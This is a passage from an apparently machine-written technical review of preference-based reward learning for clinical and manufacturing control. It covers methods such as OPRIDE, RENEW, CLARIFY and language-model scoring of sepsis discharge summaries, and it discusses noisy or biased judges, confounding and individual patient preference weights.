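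*OPRIDE* also applies pessimism in an unusual way, by lowering the discount factor where the value functions differ most. Uncertain predictions about the future then count for less.

With ten comparisons per task, *OPRIDE* averaged 65.3 on ten robot-arm tasks, against 30.4 for OPRL. Its rule for choosing which pairs to compare made a large difference on some tasks. On a peg-insertion task, it scored 79.0 with that rule and 9.7 when pairs were chosen by disagreement and everything else stayed the same.

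The study also reports results with a reward of zero on some tasks. Four of them also appear in the main comparison.

| Task | Reward of zero | OPRL, 10 comparisons | *OPRIDE*, 10 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing an object | 57.5 | 10.6 | 59.1 |
| Pushing past a wall | 81.9 | 7.4 | 102.2 |
| Playing a ball | 33.3 | 34.3 | 45.4 |
| Sweeping | 29.0 | 6.8 | 78.5 |

On three of these tasks, OPRL did much worse than a learner with no reward information. So a reward model fitted to ten answers can be worse than none, probably because it draws the policy away from sensible recorded behaviour. *OPRIDE* beat the learner with no reward information on all four tasks, but by less than two points on the first. Its lead over OPRL therefore overstates how much it learned from the ten answers.

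### Learning the dynamics from comparisons

Judges might also help to reduce the damaging error in the dynamics model. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) replaces people with a scripted judge that picks the more realistic of two simulated transitions. It keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces the total reward with the log-probability that the dynamics model gives to each trajectory. Each answer then raises the probability that the model gives to the more realistic trajectory.

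A model of the dynamics can be learned from comparisons, but it takes a very large number of them. In four small grid games, models trained from scratch on a million comparisons were about as accurate as models trained on 1,000 recorded transitions in two games, and more accurate in the other two. A comparison gives at most one bit of information about the next state, whereas a recorded transition contains the entire state. The comparisons also came from a script that had access to the true dynamics and made no mistakes.

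Hospitals and plants should therefore learn the dynamics from records and reserve comparisons for learning the reward. Comparisons may still help correct the dynamics model. RENEW starts with a model trained on records and collects answers about the transitions where the model is uncertain. With 1,600 answers, it raised the share of correct predictions in a medium-sized maze from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when transitions were chosen at random.

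### Can clinicians judge simulated patients?

In Sim-OPRL, clinicians compare simulated patients, and the model that generates them contains errors. Suppose it wrongly predicts that blood pressure recovers within an hour of a treatment, when recovery really takes several hours. A clinician asked which patient did better will choose the one with the fast recovery, and the reward model may then assign the treatment a higher reward because of it.

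Bhamidipaty and colleagues illustrate the same danger with a maze. One simulated robot reaches the goal in three steps by passing through a wall, while another takes seven steps around it. A judge who wants the task done quickly may prefer the impossible route. Asking the judge which route is more realistic avoids this, but only because anyone can see that a robot has gone through a wall. Bhamidipaty and colleagues explicitly limit their method to such obvious errors, and a blood pressure that recovers a few hours too early is much harder to spot.

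Pessimism gives some protection because Sim-OPRL avoids transitions on which its dynamics models disagree. But all five models are trained on the same records, so if confounding has made a helpful drug look harmful, they can all make the same wrong prediction.

A simulated trajectory also contains only what the records contain, so it omits things that a clinician notices at the bedside but nobody enters in a chart. The gap can be even larger in a plant, since a simulated run of the press produces temperatures and pressures but no housing for the operator to inspect. The method suits a plant only if its operators can judge a run from its readings.

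Pace and colleagues see privacy as an advantage of simulated patients. Hospitals restrict access to medical data, so it may be easier to show experts synthetic trajectories than real ones. Researchers might then be able to recruit clinicians from outside the hospital, but they would still need to establish that those clinicians can judge the trajectories. Synthetic records are also not automatically anonymous, because a model can sometimes reproduce an unusual patient from its training data.

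Their experiments can't settle the matter, because the scripted judge applied the true reward to whatever the model produced. They didn't test whether a person would find a simulated patient believable. The six people in Shin and colleagues' study gave real answers, but about recorded movements in a maze.

Oberst and Sontag consider recorded trajectories hard to interpret when a clinician sees only the actions that a new policy suggests. Their method takes a real patient's record and simulates what would have happened to that patient under the new policy. A clinician can then compare the simulated course with the real one and consult the patient's chart. In the sepsis simulator, the method exposed dangerous assumptions in a learned policy that had looked good in off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's performance from data gathered under another policy.

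Even this rests on an assumption that can't be tested with data. Suppose a patient can end up in one of four conditions, with the following probabilities under the treatment given and under an alternative.

| Condition | Treatment given | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 30% | 25% |
| 4 | 20% | 50% |

The patient ended up in condition 2. Oberst and Sontag show that two causal models fit these figures equally well, but one implies condition 3 under the alternative and the other implies condition 4. Their method rules out condition 3 as implausible, because the alternative makes condition 3 less likely and leaves condition 2 as likely as before. The rule is sensible, but it could not be confirmed with any number of records.

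A hospital could check its own simulator by mixing real and simulated courses of treatment and asking clinicians to pick out the simulated ones. Clinicians who succeed can also explain which details looked wrong, so that engineers can work on those errors. If clinicians can't tell the difference, the simulator may be accurate, or its errors may be too subtle for them to notice. Comparing the simulated courses with held-out records would help to distinguish between these two explanations.

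A hospital that is still unsure can instead ask its clinicians to compare real patients' records. In the sepsis simulation, this nearly tripled the number of comparisons.

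## Can comparisons be taken from records instead of asked for?

Clinicians and operators make judgements in their ordinary work, and many of these leave a record. A doctor writes a discharge summary. A nurse rejects a program's recommendation and does something else. An operator sees the press drifting, takes over from the automatic controller and lowers the melt temperature. A program can turn each of these into a comparison without asking anyone a question.

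Taking comparisons from records can save clinicians a lot of time. If a clinician needed five minutes to grade a discharge summary, 25,000 summaries would take more than 2,000 hours. But doctors write these summaries to inform the next doctor, not to rank treatments, so someone has to work out what the summaries imply about which treatment was better.

### Scoring discharge summaries

*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of 25,370 intensive-care stays by patients with sepsis at one American hospital. The patient survived in 21,493 of them. The records cover up to three days around the diagnosis in four-hour steps. At each step, the policy chooses one of five levels of intravenous fluid and one of five levels of vasopressors.

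A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored each patient's discharge summary from 1 to 5. It had detailed instructions but no special training for the task.

| Score | Course of the illness |
|---|---|
| 1 | Died after a rapid decline that treatment might have changed |
| 2 | Died after a long or largely irreversible decline |
| 3 | Survived with severe lasting damage or close to death |
| 4 | Survived and partly recovered |
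| 5 | Survived and recovered well |

The model also gave each summary a relevance η between 0 and 1, which is higher when the summary describes the treatment of sepsis in detail. Two patients with different scores can then form a comparison, in which the higher score wins. If *y*ᵢ is the higher score and *y*ⱼ the lower, the loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\Big[w_{ij}\log\big(1+e^{\,m_{ij}-(R_i-R_j)}\big)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb E\big[r(s,a)^2\big]$$

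$$w_{ij}=(y_i-y_j)\,\eta_i\,\eta_j,\qquad m_{ij}=m_0+\alpha\,(y_i-y_j)$$

where *R* is the total learned reward of a patient's trajectory and *r* the reward for a single step. With *w* = 1, *m* = 0 and λ = 0, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

The weight *w* makes a comparison count more when the scores are far apart and both summaries are relevant. A pair with scores of 5 and 3 and relevances of 0.9 and 0.8 has a weight of 2 × 0.72 = 1.44. With scores of 5 and 1 and the same relevances, the weight would be 2.88.

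The margin *m* sets how far apart the two totals should be. If *m*₀ is 0 and α is 0.5, the pair with scores of 5 and 3 has a margin of 1. When their totals differ by 1, the loss before weighting is still 0.69, the same as for two equal totals without a margin, so training keeps pushing them apart. By contrast, STAR limits the gap to prevent overfitting. In the loss here, the last term provides the restraint by penalising large rewards at any step, with a strength set by λ.

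Every pair whose scores differ by 3 or 4 compares a survivor with a patient who died. These pairs have the largest margins and, among pairs of equal relevance, the largest weights. The loss therefore depends heavily on survival, which can be read from the hospital's database without a language model.

### Agreement with clinicians and outcomes

Three clinicians also scored 150 of the summaries. Tan and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The kappa was 0.910 between the model and the clinicians and 0.917 among the clinicians. The model gave exactly the same score as a clinician 72.2% of the time, and two clinicians matched 73.6% of the time. Agreement on relevance was lower, at 0.661 between the model and the clinicians and 0.684 among the clinicians.

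The model did about as well as another clinician at reading summaries. But survival is usually obvious from a summary, and it separates scores of 1 and 2 from the rest, which makes a high kappa easier to reach. Measuring agreement among survivors alone would be a harder test.

The study compares the learned reward with three hand-written ones that are common in sepsis research:

- The mortality reward is zero until the last step, then positive for survival and negative for death.
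- The SOFA–lactate reward penalises organ failure (measured by the SOFA score), any worsening of it and rising blood lactate at every step, and adds a final reward for the outcome.
- The NEWS2 reward subtracts an early-warning score at every step, based on vital signs such as breathing rate and blood pressure, with a penalty at the end for death.

The table shows how patients' total rewards correlate with six outcomes. For the last column, Tan and colleagues shuffled the scores among the patients before fitting the reward.

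| Outcome | Learned | Mortality | SOFA–lactate | NEWS2 | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days without organ support, first week | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.22 | −0.06 |
| Time to recover from shock | −0.22 | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.12 | 0.10 |
| Death in hospital | −0.57 | −0.64 | −0.63 | −0.48 | 0.03 |
| Amount of fluid | −0.18 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Amount of vasopressors | −0.30 | −0.15 | −0.08 | −0.17 | 0.12 |
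| Independence at discharge | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.41 | −0.02 |

The learned reward had the strongest correlation with every outcome except death. Leaving out the relevance weights weakened its correlations slightly, for example from 0.48 to 0.44 for days without organ support.

The correlation of −0.64 with death looks odd, because a reward that is positive for every survivor and negative for every death should have a correlation of −1. Perhaps the reward and the outcome use different time limits. Either way, the row for death is hard to interpret.

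The figure for independence at discharge is partly circular. Tan and colleagues based this outcome on where the patient went after leaving hospital, and the language model had that same information, with instructions on how to use it in the score.

The shuffled scores show that the fitting procedure doesn't produce such correlations by itself, but not that the summaries add any information beyond survival. A better control would form pairs from survival alone and fit a reward to them with the same loss. In the chemotherapy simulations of Xu and colleagues, a reward learned from comparisons based only on survival beat the plain +1 and −1, so some of the advantage here may come from the fitting. Tan and colleagues answer a similar objection by noting that NEWS2 also gives a reward at every step and does worse, but NEWS2 may simply be a poor measure of recovery.

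They also tested the reward on 4,404 patients in Amsterdam. Some variables were missing there, so they fitted a second version on the American data without those variables and applied it unchanged. Its correlation with days without organ support was 0.74, against 0.60 to 0.68 for the hand-written rewards. Its correlation with death was −0.69, again slightly weaker than the mortality reward's −0.76.

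### Hindsight and sicker patients

Doctors write discharge summaries after the outcome is known. A decision that looked reasonable on the first night may be described as a mistake if the patient died, or as good judgement if the patient recovered. The language model scores the doctor's account, and the three clinicians who checked the model read the same account, so their agreement can't reveal this error.

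The score also reflects the patient as much as the treatment. A healthy 40-year-old with a mild infection will probably get a 5 with any competent care, while a frail patient with metastatic cancer may get a 2 even with the best care available. The problem of different starting states arises again here and affects almost every pair.

Confounding is dangerous here because the reward model takes the doses as inputs, so it can learn to penalise vasopressors merely because sicker patients receive more of them. In the fitted model, higher doses of fluid and vasopressors consistently lowered the reward for less severely ill patients. This may reflect sound medicine or confounding, and we cannot tell which from the correlations. Success in Amsterdam doesn't rule out confounding, since sicker patients get more vasopressors there too.

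The results for the policies have a related weakness. Policies trained on different rewards are hard to compare using records, so Tan and colleagues measured how far the doses each patient received were from those a policy recommended. They estimated how outcomes changed as this distance grew, adjusting for age, other illnesses and four measures of the patient's initial condition. The table shows the change in outcomes when the distance increases by one standard deviation.

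| Outcome | Learned | Mortality | SOFA–lactate | NEWS2 | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of death | × 1.62 | × 1.65 | × 1.65 | × 1.36 | × 0.99 |
| Days without organ support | −0.84 | −0.62 | −0.64 | −0.49 | +0.21 |
| Hours to recover from shock | +7.8 | +5.1 | +5.4 | +6.5 | −4.2 |

Patients whose treatment was close to the learned policy did better, and for the two measures of recovery the difference was larger than for the other policies. But the random policy picks doses without regard to the patient, and patients whose treatment was further from it recovered from shock 4.2 hours sooner, a statistically significant difference.

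The likely reason is that untreated patients are further from the random policy and are mostly the less sick ones, so distance from that policy is associated with good outcomes. With dose levels from 0 to 4, a patient who receives no drug is on average 2 levels away from a random dose, while a patient on the middle dose is only 1.2 levels away. A policy that recommends little treatment would benefit from the opposite association, because the patients furthest from it are the ones who needed a lot. The adjustment accounts only for the patient's initial condition, so it misses later changes, such as deterioration on the second day.

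Tan and colleagues say that these are associations, not causal effects, and that some confounding may remain. They add that the language model may pass on biases in how doctors write, that notes vary in quality, and that requiring a discharge summary favours well-documented stays. Before anyone relies on the policy, they want it to run alongside real care without influencing treatment.

### Overrides as preferences

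*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording a comparison each time a clinician overrides a computer program's recommendation. In a review the paper cites, clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts. Hospitals usually regard overrides as a failure of the program or the clinician, but they also show what the clinician preferred. If the program recommends *r* and the clinician does *a′*, the clinician preferred *a′* to *r* for that patient. A clinician who changes only the dose gives more information, because the change shows the direction in which the recommendation was wrong.

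An override can have several causes, and only some of them concern the quality of the recommendation.

| Why the clinician overrode | What the program should do |
|---|---|
| Knew something about the patient that was not in the record | Add that information to the state |
| Had the same information and disagreed | Update the reward model |
| Agreed, but lacked time or staff | Leave the override out |
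| Had to follow a clinic protocol | Record the protocol as context |
| Did not feel able to carry it out | Update the estimate of the clinician's competence |

Clinicians rarely state the cause, so the program has to infer it from their past choices and those of their colleagues.

To separate competence from preference, Singh and colleagues give each clinician a competence κ between 0 and 1 for each area of medicine. The Bradley–Terry formula becomes

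$$P(a'\succ r)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\kappa)\,[R(s,a',c)-R(s,r,c)]}},\qquad \beta(\kappa)=\beta_0+\beta_1\kappa$$

where *c* is the context, including how the clinic is paid. The factor β also serves as the weight of the clinician's choices in the loss.

Singh and colleagues describe a problem they call suppression bias. Their main example is an SGLT2 inhibitor, a heart failure drug that guidelines recommend. Of 50 clinicians, 35 have never started a patient on it and refer the patient to a cardiologist instead. A program that counts all choices equally rates the drug as a bad recommendation and stops suggesting it.

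Whether the weights correct it depends on the constants β₀ and β₁, for which Singh and colleagues give no values. Suppose the 35 clinicians have a competence of 0.2 and the other 15, who accept the drug, have 0.9. Because β enters the loss twice, each clinician's influence on the reward is initially proportional to β². With β₀ = β₁ = 1, the 15 have a total influence of 54 against 50 for the 35, so the drug narrowly wins. If β₁ is 0.5 instead, the totals are 32 and 42, and the drug loses.

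Estimating competence is harder still. The program alternates between fitting the reward and rating each clinician by how well the current reward predicts that clinician's choices. If the first reward follows the majority, it predicts the 15 experienced clinicians' choices badly, so they look incompetent and their choices count for less in the next round. Singh and colleagues recognise this circularity. They would base the first ratings on credentials and experience, and reject any reward model whose preferred actions are associated with worse outcomes. They acknowledge that this check needs the same careful separation of cause and association as the sepsis study.

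They list other ways the method can fail. A clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without thinking looks like a strong supporter of them. If the most competent clinicians share a bad habit, the weights amplify it. And if the program wrongly stops making a recommendation, nobody can accept or override it, so no new data can correct the mistake.

Singh and colleagues developed the proposal while working on a live system for chronic disease, but they report no test of it on data. They say that validation is under way.

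### Operators who take over

Robotics researchers have built working versions of a similar idea. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026), the robot's policy keeps running in the background when an operator takes control. At regular intervals it predicts what it would have done, and the program pairs each prediction with what the operator did next, so one takeover can yield several comparisons. The program leaves out predictions that the operator accepts when handing back control.

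The timing of a human takeover is also informative. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) therefore adds comparisons among pieces of the robot's behaviour before the takeover and tests different assumptions about how to rank them. *PreferenceFlow* (2026) uses such comparisons to steer an existing policy without retraining it.

A moulding plant could take comparisons from its control logs. If the controller sets the melt temperature to 240 °C and the operator changes it to 232 °C, the log records a preference for 232 °C. But the log covers housings made at only one of the two temperatures. The operator compared the settings rather than the resulting housings, which is harder. An operator may also be busy elsewhere, so the absence of a correction is weak evidence that the controller was right.

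### Vision-language models as judges

A camera recording contains no judgement, but a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, can supply one. Researchers have a reason to try this because human judges are so expensive that most preference research on robots relies on scripted ones, according to *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026).

In *SPEAR*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked five such models which of two images showed more progress on a task, and let them abstain. Both images came from the same demonstration, a set number of frames apart.

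| Frames apart | Abstained | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 75.9% | 61.5% |
| 6–10 | 70.5% | 84.9% |
| 11–20 | 67.4% | 97.1% |
| 21–30 | 48.3% | 99.2% |
| 31 or more | 28.3% | 99.7% |

The models were reliable when the difference was obvious and abstained most when it was not. Wu and colleagues therefore multiply a pair's information gain by the predicted chance that the model will answer. On a drawer-opening task with a simulated judge that made similar errors, this raised success from 21.0% with information gain alone to 80.7%.

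The judge required little staff time but was slower than people. It took about 31 seconds per comparison on powerful hardware, while the people in the study by Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds. Wu and colleagues also trained a real robot arm to open a drawer, open a window and push a ball, using 500 to 720 comparisons per task from a smaller model. Someone had to put the object back after every 50 steps, or about 360 times for the drawer. Wu and colleagues report how long training took to converge, but not how often the finished policies succeeded.

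The order of the images can affect a label more than their content. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), small models labelled every pair in both orders, and on four simulated tasks at least 80% of the labels favoured the second image, so no more than about 40% of the pairs can have received the same answer in both orders. Asking twice and discarding contradictions would catch this error but require twice as many queries. The study limits the damage differently, by using the labels only for potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged even if the labels are wrong.

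Automatic judges look better than they are when tested on successful demonstrations, because the later image is nearly always the better one. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 such judges on 1,117 videos of real robots that often failed. A control that used only elapsed time scored better than all of them on the usual measure of progress.

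The best judges could still rank finished runs. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and two other judges picked the most complete run of a task at least three-quarters of the time, while random guessing would have been right less than half the time. Noticing setbacks during a run was much harder. When GPT-6.1 Sol compared pairs of images, it detected 36% of setbacks, and only a third of the setbacks it reported were real. When it was shown the whole video in order, 74% of the setbacks it reported were real, but it detected only 24% of setbacks.

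Judges generally did worst when objects were in the wrong place, because a neat placement looks like progress unless the judge checks it against the instruction. None of them could report that the camera had missed the decisive spot. When an image showed nothing relevant, most judges that compared pairs still reported progress.

These judges also agree less with people on harder tasks. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three reward models with human rankings of real robot runs. The models ranked 72% to 77% of pairs correctly for picking up and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% for using tools, where guessing would give 50%. In one of their own recordings, a robot knocked a lid into a bowl that it had been told to avoid, and all three models kept raising the reward. They argue that the models make such errors because the training data contain too few failures. Showing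 one of the models real videos of failures improved its agreement with people.

None of these tests took place on a production line. The review *Embodied intelligent industrial robotics* (2025) warns that language models and vision-language-action models, which plan or control what a robot does, lack industrial knowledge, so plans taken directly from them would not meet a factory's specifications. Models that judge a robot's work may well have the same gap. The closest case to precision work is a surgical robot in a laboratory. In *Phase-and-First-Arrival VLM Feedback for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning in Surgical Manipulation* (2026), a model's verdict on whether the robot had succeeded matched a person's in 41 of 45 videos. The model did worst on a task whose phases look alike from a single camera.

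That study also shows that asking the model a narrow question helps. The trained robot picked up a block in 18 of 20 trials when the model's feedback identified which phase the robot had reached and when, compared with 11 when the feedback was a single score.

### When a cheap judge can replace an expert

An automated judge can replace an expert only if its input contains what the expert would look at. A model could plausibly sort warped housings from flat ones using images from a camera above the press, but even a larger model couldn't detect stress inside the plastic, because the images don't show it. Similarly, a discharge summary records how a patient fared, but not how the same patient would have fared on a lower dose.

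Whether a judge's errors are random or systematic matters more than how often they occur. Roughly twice as many answers make up for a judge that is wrong at random in 10% of comparisons, but if the judge always prefers the shinier housing, more answers only strengthen the reward model's tendency to score shine as quality. Training people or models on such answers spreads the error further. *Preference VLM* (2025), which combines human and model labels, warns that a bias in the human feedback can pass into the model and then into the policy, and suggests standardising the feedback in industrial use.

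How the answers are used also matters. Liang and colleagues point out that choosing among finished runs requires only a correct ranking, whereas training pushes a policy toward whatever the judge overrates. They cite an experiment in which training against a fixed learned reward increased both the successes and the cases where the robot handled the wrong object. A plant could therefore use a model to pick the week's best twenty runs for an operator to compare long before it uses the model to train the controller.

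Experts should test whether a judge copies an error by checking it on pairs where the easy clue doesn't distinguish the two. For sepsis, clinicians would compare two survivors who were equally ill on arrival, using the charts instead of the discharge summaries. For the press, the plant would cut open and compare two housings that look equally good to the camera.

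## What if the judges are unsure, mistaken or in disagreement?

Most algorithms that learn from comparisons assume that a judge can rank any two results, that wrong answers are random, and that all judges have the same reward in mind. A clinician comparing two fortnights of insulin treatment can violate all three assumptions. She may be unable to weigh tighter glucose control against fewer dangerous lows, she may remember the last few days of each record best, and she may worry less about the lows than the colleague who judges the next pair.

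### Scripted judges with human weaknesses

Early experiments with deep networks mostly used a scripted judge that never made a mistake. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, considered this unrealistic and wrote five other judges to set beside the perfect one. All six start from a version of the Bradley–Terry formula,

$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\frac{e^{\beta G_1}}{e^{\beta G_1}+e^{\beta G_2}},\qquad G=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\,r_t$$

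where *r*ₜ is the true reward at step *t* of a segment with *H* steps. A larger β makes the judge more consistent, and a γ below 1 gives more weight to the end of the segment.

| Judge | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Perfect | Always picks the higher total |
| Random | Uses the formula with β = 1, so it is often wrong about close pairs |
| Short-sighted | Uses γ = 0.9, so the last 10 of 50 steps carry about two-thirds of the weight |
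| Skipping | Gives no answer if both segments are poor |
| Equal | Answers "equal" if the totals are close |
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however obvious the pair |

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both methods performed well with judges who skipped questions or answered "equal". On harder tasks such as four-legged walking, these judges were more useful than the perfect one. Both methods often did badly with the random and mistaken judges. Lee and colleagues do not discuss the effect of short-sightedness separately.

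The random judge answers with the probabilities assumed by the reward model, so its answers are not misleading on average, but each one carries less information. The mistaken judge does more harm when one segment is clearly better. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if two segments differ by 5 in total reward, a judge should give a wrong answer about once in 150 comparisons, but the mistaken judge gives one in ten. To fit that error rate, training has to shrink the predicted difference from 5 to log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2.

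Lee and colleagues found that it hardly helped to treat every answer as slightly uncertain, as STAR does. They used a target of 0.95 instead of 1.

### Errors that follow a pattern

The mistaken judge of 2021 was equally likely to be wrong about any pair, but people tend to misjudge particular kinds of pairs. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, scripted judges that do the same. One errs more often when the two segments are similar. Another's errors depend on how much force the robot's joints use, since large forces can make a movement look unstable. They also tested errors on exactly the pairs the reward model is least certain about.

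Researchers tested RIME, a leading method for detecting and removing wrong answers, with 10% to 40% of answers wrong. Some errors that followed a pattern hurt RIME much more than random errors did, and a method with no error detection did better in most settings. But on two-legged walking, RIME coped better with force-related errors than with random ones, so a pattern did not always make errors harder to find.

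RIME treats answers that fit the reward model badly as likely errors, which works only if wrong answers are the unusual ones. Suppose an operator can't see hairline cracks on dark housings and so keeps preferring cracked dark housings to slightly scuffed pale ones. The reward model learns to score dark housings highly. The operator's wrong answers then fit the model, and RIME treats an occasional correct answer as the likely error.

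Li and colleagues found similar patterns in the errors of language models used as judges.

### Pairs that are too similar

Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *CLARIFY*, try to avoid asking about pairs that people can't tell apart. Their method works with recorded data:

1. The judge answers an initial batch of questions and skips the unclear ones.
2. The program trains an encoder, a network that turns each segment into a point in space. Training pushes apart the segments that the judge could rank and pulls together those that the judge skipped.
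3. A further term in the loss keeps preferred segments near other preferred ones, and rejected segments near other rejected ones.
4. The program favours new pairs at distances where the judge has usually been able to answer. Among these, it asks about the pairs on which its reward models disagree most.

In CLARIFY's main test, the scripted judge skipped any pair of segments whose total rewards differed by less than half the average total for segments of that length. Over seven robot-arm tasks, the final success rate averaged 58% with CLARIFY, 46% with OPRL and 87% with the true reward. On a hammering task, the judge could answer 63% of CLARIFY's questions but only 13% of OPRL's, which OPRL chose by disagreement alone.

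Asking only the clearest questions lowered success on a dial-turning task from 77.5% to 61.3%, probably because the selected pairs were too similar.

These results seem to conflict with those of Lee and colleagues, who found that choosing uncertain pairs gave the best policies even though it produced more "equal" answers. The difference may arise because their test used "equal" answers to train the reward model, whereas CLARIFY uses skipped pairs to train only the encoder. A plant that lets its operators answer "equal" therefore has less reason to avoid close pairs.

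### How often judges agree

Mu and colleagues also asked people to judge a simulated two-legged walker, collecting 100 answers in each of three runs per method. People's answers matched the simulator's reward 87% of the time on CLARIFY's pairs and 67% of the time on OPRL's. So the error rate depends on the questions as well as the judge.

If the errors were random, each answer could provide up to 0.44 bits of information with CLARIFY, which had the lower error rate, and up to 0.08 bits with OPRL. OPRL would then need more than five times as many answers to obtain the same information. The policy trained with CLARIFY earned an average reward of 421, compared with 266 for OPRL.

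The table sets these figures beside others from experiments with people and beside what researchers assume.

| Who agreed with what | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two clinicians, scoring the same discharge summary from 1 to 5 | 73.6% |
| One person, with the reward that the same person wrote for a drone | 60.7% |
| People, with a simulator's reward, on pairs chosen by OPRL | 66.7% |
| People, with a simulator's reward, on pairs chosen by CLARIFY | 87.1% |
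| Scripted judges in most experiments | 100% |
| The mistaken judge of Lee and colleagues | 90% |
| The judges of Li and colleagues | 60–90% |

The usual assumptions of no errors or 10% errors look optimistic compared with the human figures. The comparison is rough, because a person who disagrees with a simulator's reward may have a good reason, and two clinicians who give scores of 4 and 5 disagree only slightly.

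None of these figures measures how often two clinicians would choose the same treatment for the same patient, or how often two inspectors would prefer the same housing. The clinicians in the first row only graded how patients had fared. The food extruder study came closest to measuring agreement about products, because its three operators compared the same 14 pairs of frozen samples. They ended up preferring different settings, but that doesn't show how much of the difference came from taste and how much from error.

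A hospital can distinguish random mistakes from real disagreement by showing clinicians some pairs twice. Suppose each of two clinicians repeats her own earlier answer 80% of the time. If they have the same values and their mistakes are random, they should also agree with each other about 80% of the time. If they agree on only 60% of pairs, they probably want different things. The hospital should wait weeks before the second showing, so that the clinicians don't just remember their answers. The test can't reveal a mistake that both make consistently.

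### Indifference, incomparability and disagreement

Many programs record both a judge's answer of "neither" and a 50–50 split between judges as half a vote for each side. Whether that is right depends on the reason for the answer, because a judge who answers "neither" may not care, while judges who split evenly may all care a great deal.

Indifference is the simple case. *Patients' preference for olanzapine orodispersible tablet compared with conventional oral tablet* compares two forms of one antipsychotic drug, a tablet that dissolves in the mouth and an ordinary one. If a patient doesn't mind which form she takes, half a vote for each records her view correctly.

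Two options are incomparable when each is better in a different way and the judge can't weigh those advantages against each other. Zhong and Wang (2026), in *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)*, give the example of epilepsy drugs that prevent seizures, which lets patients keep driving, but make them drowsy. A clinician who doesn't know whether driving or alertness matters more to the patient has no basis for ranking such a drug against a weaker one with fewer side effects.

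A small improvement to one drug helps to show whether the clinician is indifferent between the two or can't compare them. If she is indifferent, she will prefer the stronger drug as soon as it causes noticeably less nausea, but if she can't compare them, slightly less nausea won't give her a preference.

Half votes then distort the reward model. Suppose the stronger drug has two versions, the original and one that causes less nausea. The clinician always prefers the version with less nausea to the original, but she can't rank either against the weaker drug. The Bradley–Terry model that best fits one answer on each of these three pairs gives only an 82% chance that she prefers the version with less nausea, because the half votes pull both versions' scores towards the weaker drug's score and so towards each other. Discarding the pairs she can't rank removes the distortion, as would comparing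 the drugs by Pareto dominance.

Half votes for ties helped Xu and colleagues reach their best result in the chemotherapy simulations, but the preference rule in those simulations treated two survivals, or two deaths, as truly equal.

Judges can disagree even when each has a clear answer. Templin, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, cite an experiment in which patients and health providers ranked six attributes of cholesterol-lowering drugs. Patients ranked the risk of liver damage first, how they had to take the drug second, and how often they had to take it third. Providers ranked how and how often patients took the drug last.

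If patients choose one drug and an equal number of providers choose the other, a reward model trained on their pooled answers gives both drugs the same score, even though each person prefers one drug to the other. Collecting more answers with the same split makes the tie look more certain.

### A separate trade-off for each patient

Dynamic treatment regimes are policies that adapt each treatment decision to the patient's course so far. Statisticians who work on them can preserve differences between patients' preferences by estimating from pooled data what each treatment does, and estimating separately how much each patient values each outcome.

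Butler, Laber and colleagues (2018), in *Incorporating Patient Preferences into Estimation of Optimal Individualized Treatment Rules*, did this for a choice between two treatments with two outcomes. Kosorok, Freeman and Leete (2021), in *Precision Medicine*, explain why the method doesn't simply ask patients for a weight: choosing one sensibly would take special training. Patients instead answer yes-or-no questions, and the program infers a hidden preference *h*. The value of an efficacy *F* and a tolerability *S*, both scored so that higher is better, is

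$$U=\Phi(h)\,F+\big(1-\Phi(h)\big)\,S$$

where Φ is the same function as in preferential Bayesian optimisation and turns *h* into a weight between 0 and 1. The chance of a "yes" to question *j* is a logistic function of α₀ⱼ + α₁ⱼ*h*.

Suppose drug A has a predicted efficacy of 80 and a tolerability of 40, and drug B has 60 and 70. One patient has *h* = 0.84, which gives efficacy a weight of 0.8. Another has *h* = −0.25, which gives efficacy a weight of 0.4.

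| Patient | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on efficacy 0.8 | **72** | 62 |
| Weight on efficacy 0.4 | 56 | **66** |
| Average of the two weights, 0.6 | 64 | 64 |

The first patient should receive drug A and the second drug B. A program that averaged their weights would score the drugs equally, and whichever drug it gave both patients, one patient would lose 10 points.

The questionnaire has to distinguish between these patients. In one of Zhong and Wang's simulated questions, α₀ is −1.64 and α₁ is 2.35, so the first patient would say "yes" 58% of the time and the second 10%. In another, α₀ is 0.42 and α₁ is 0.16, and the chances are 64% and 59%. An answer to that question reveals almost nothing about which patient gave it, so a short questionnaire needs well-chosen questions.

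Butler and colleagues applied their method to a trial of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia, using nine questions about patients' attitudes to medication. Newer drugs tended to be better for symptoms, while the older perphenazine tended to be better for side effects. Recommendations based on individual weights fell between those based on symptoms alone and those based on side effects alone.

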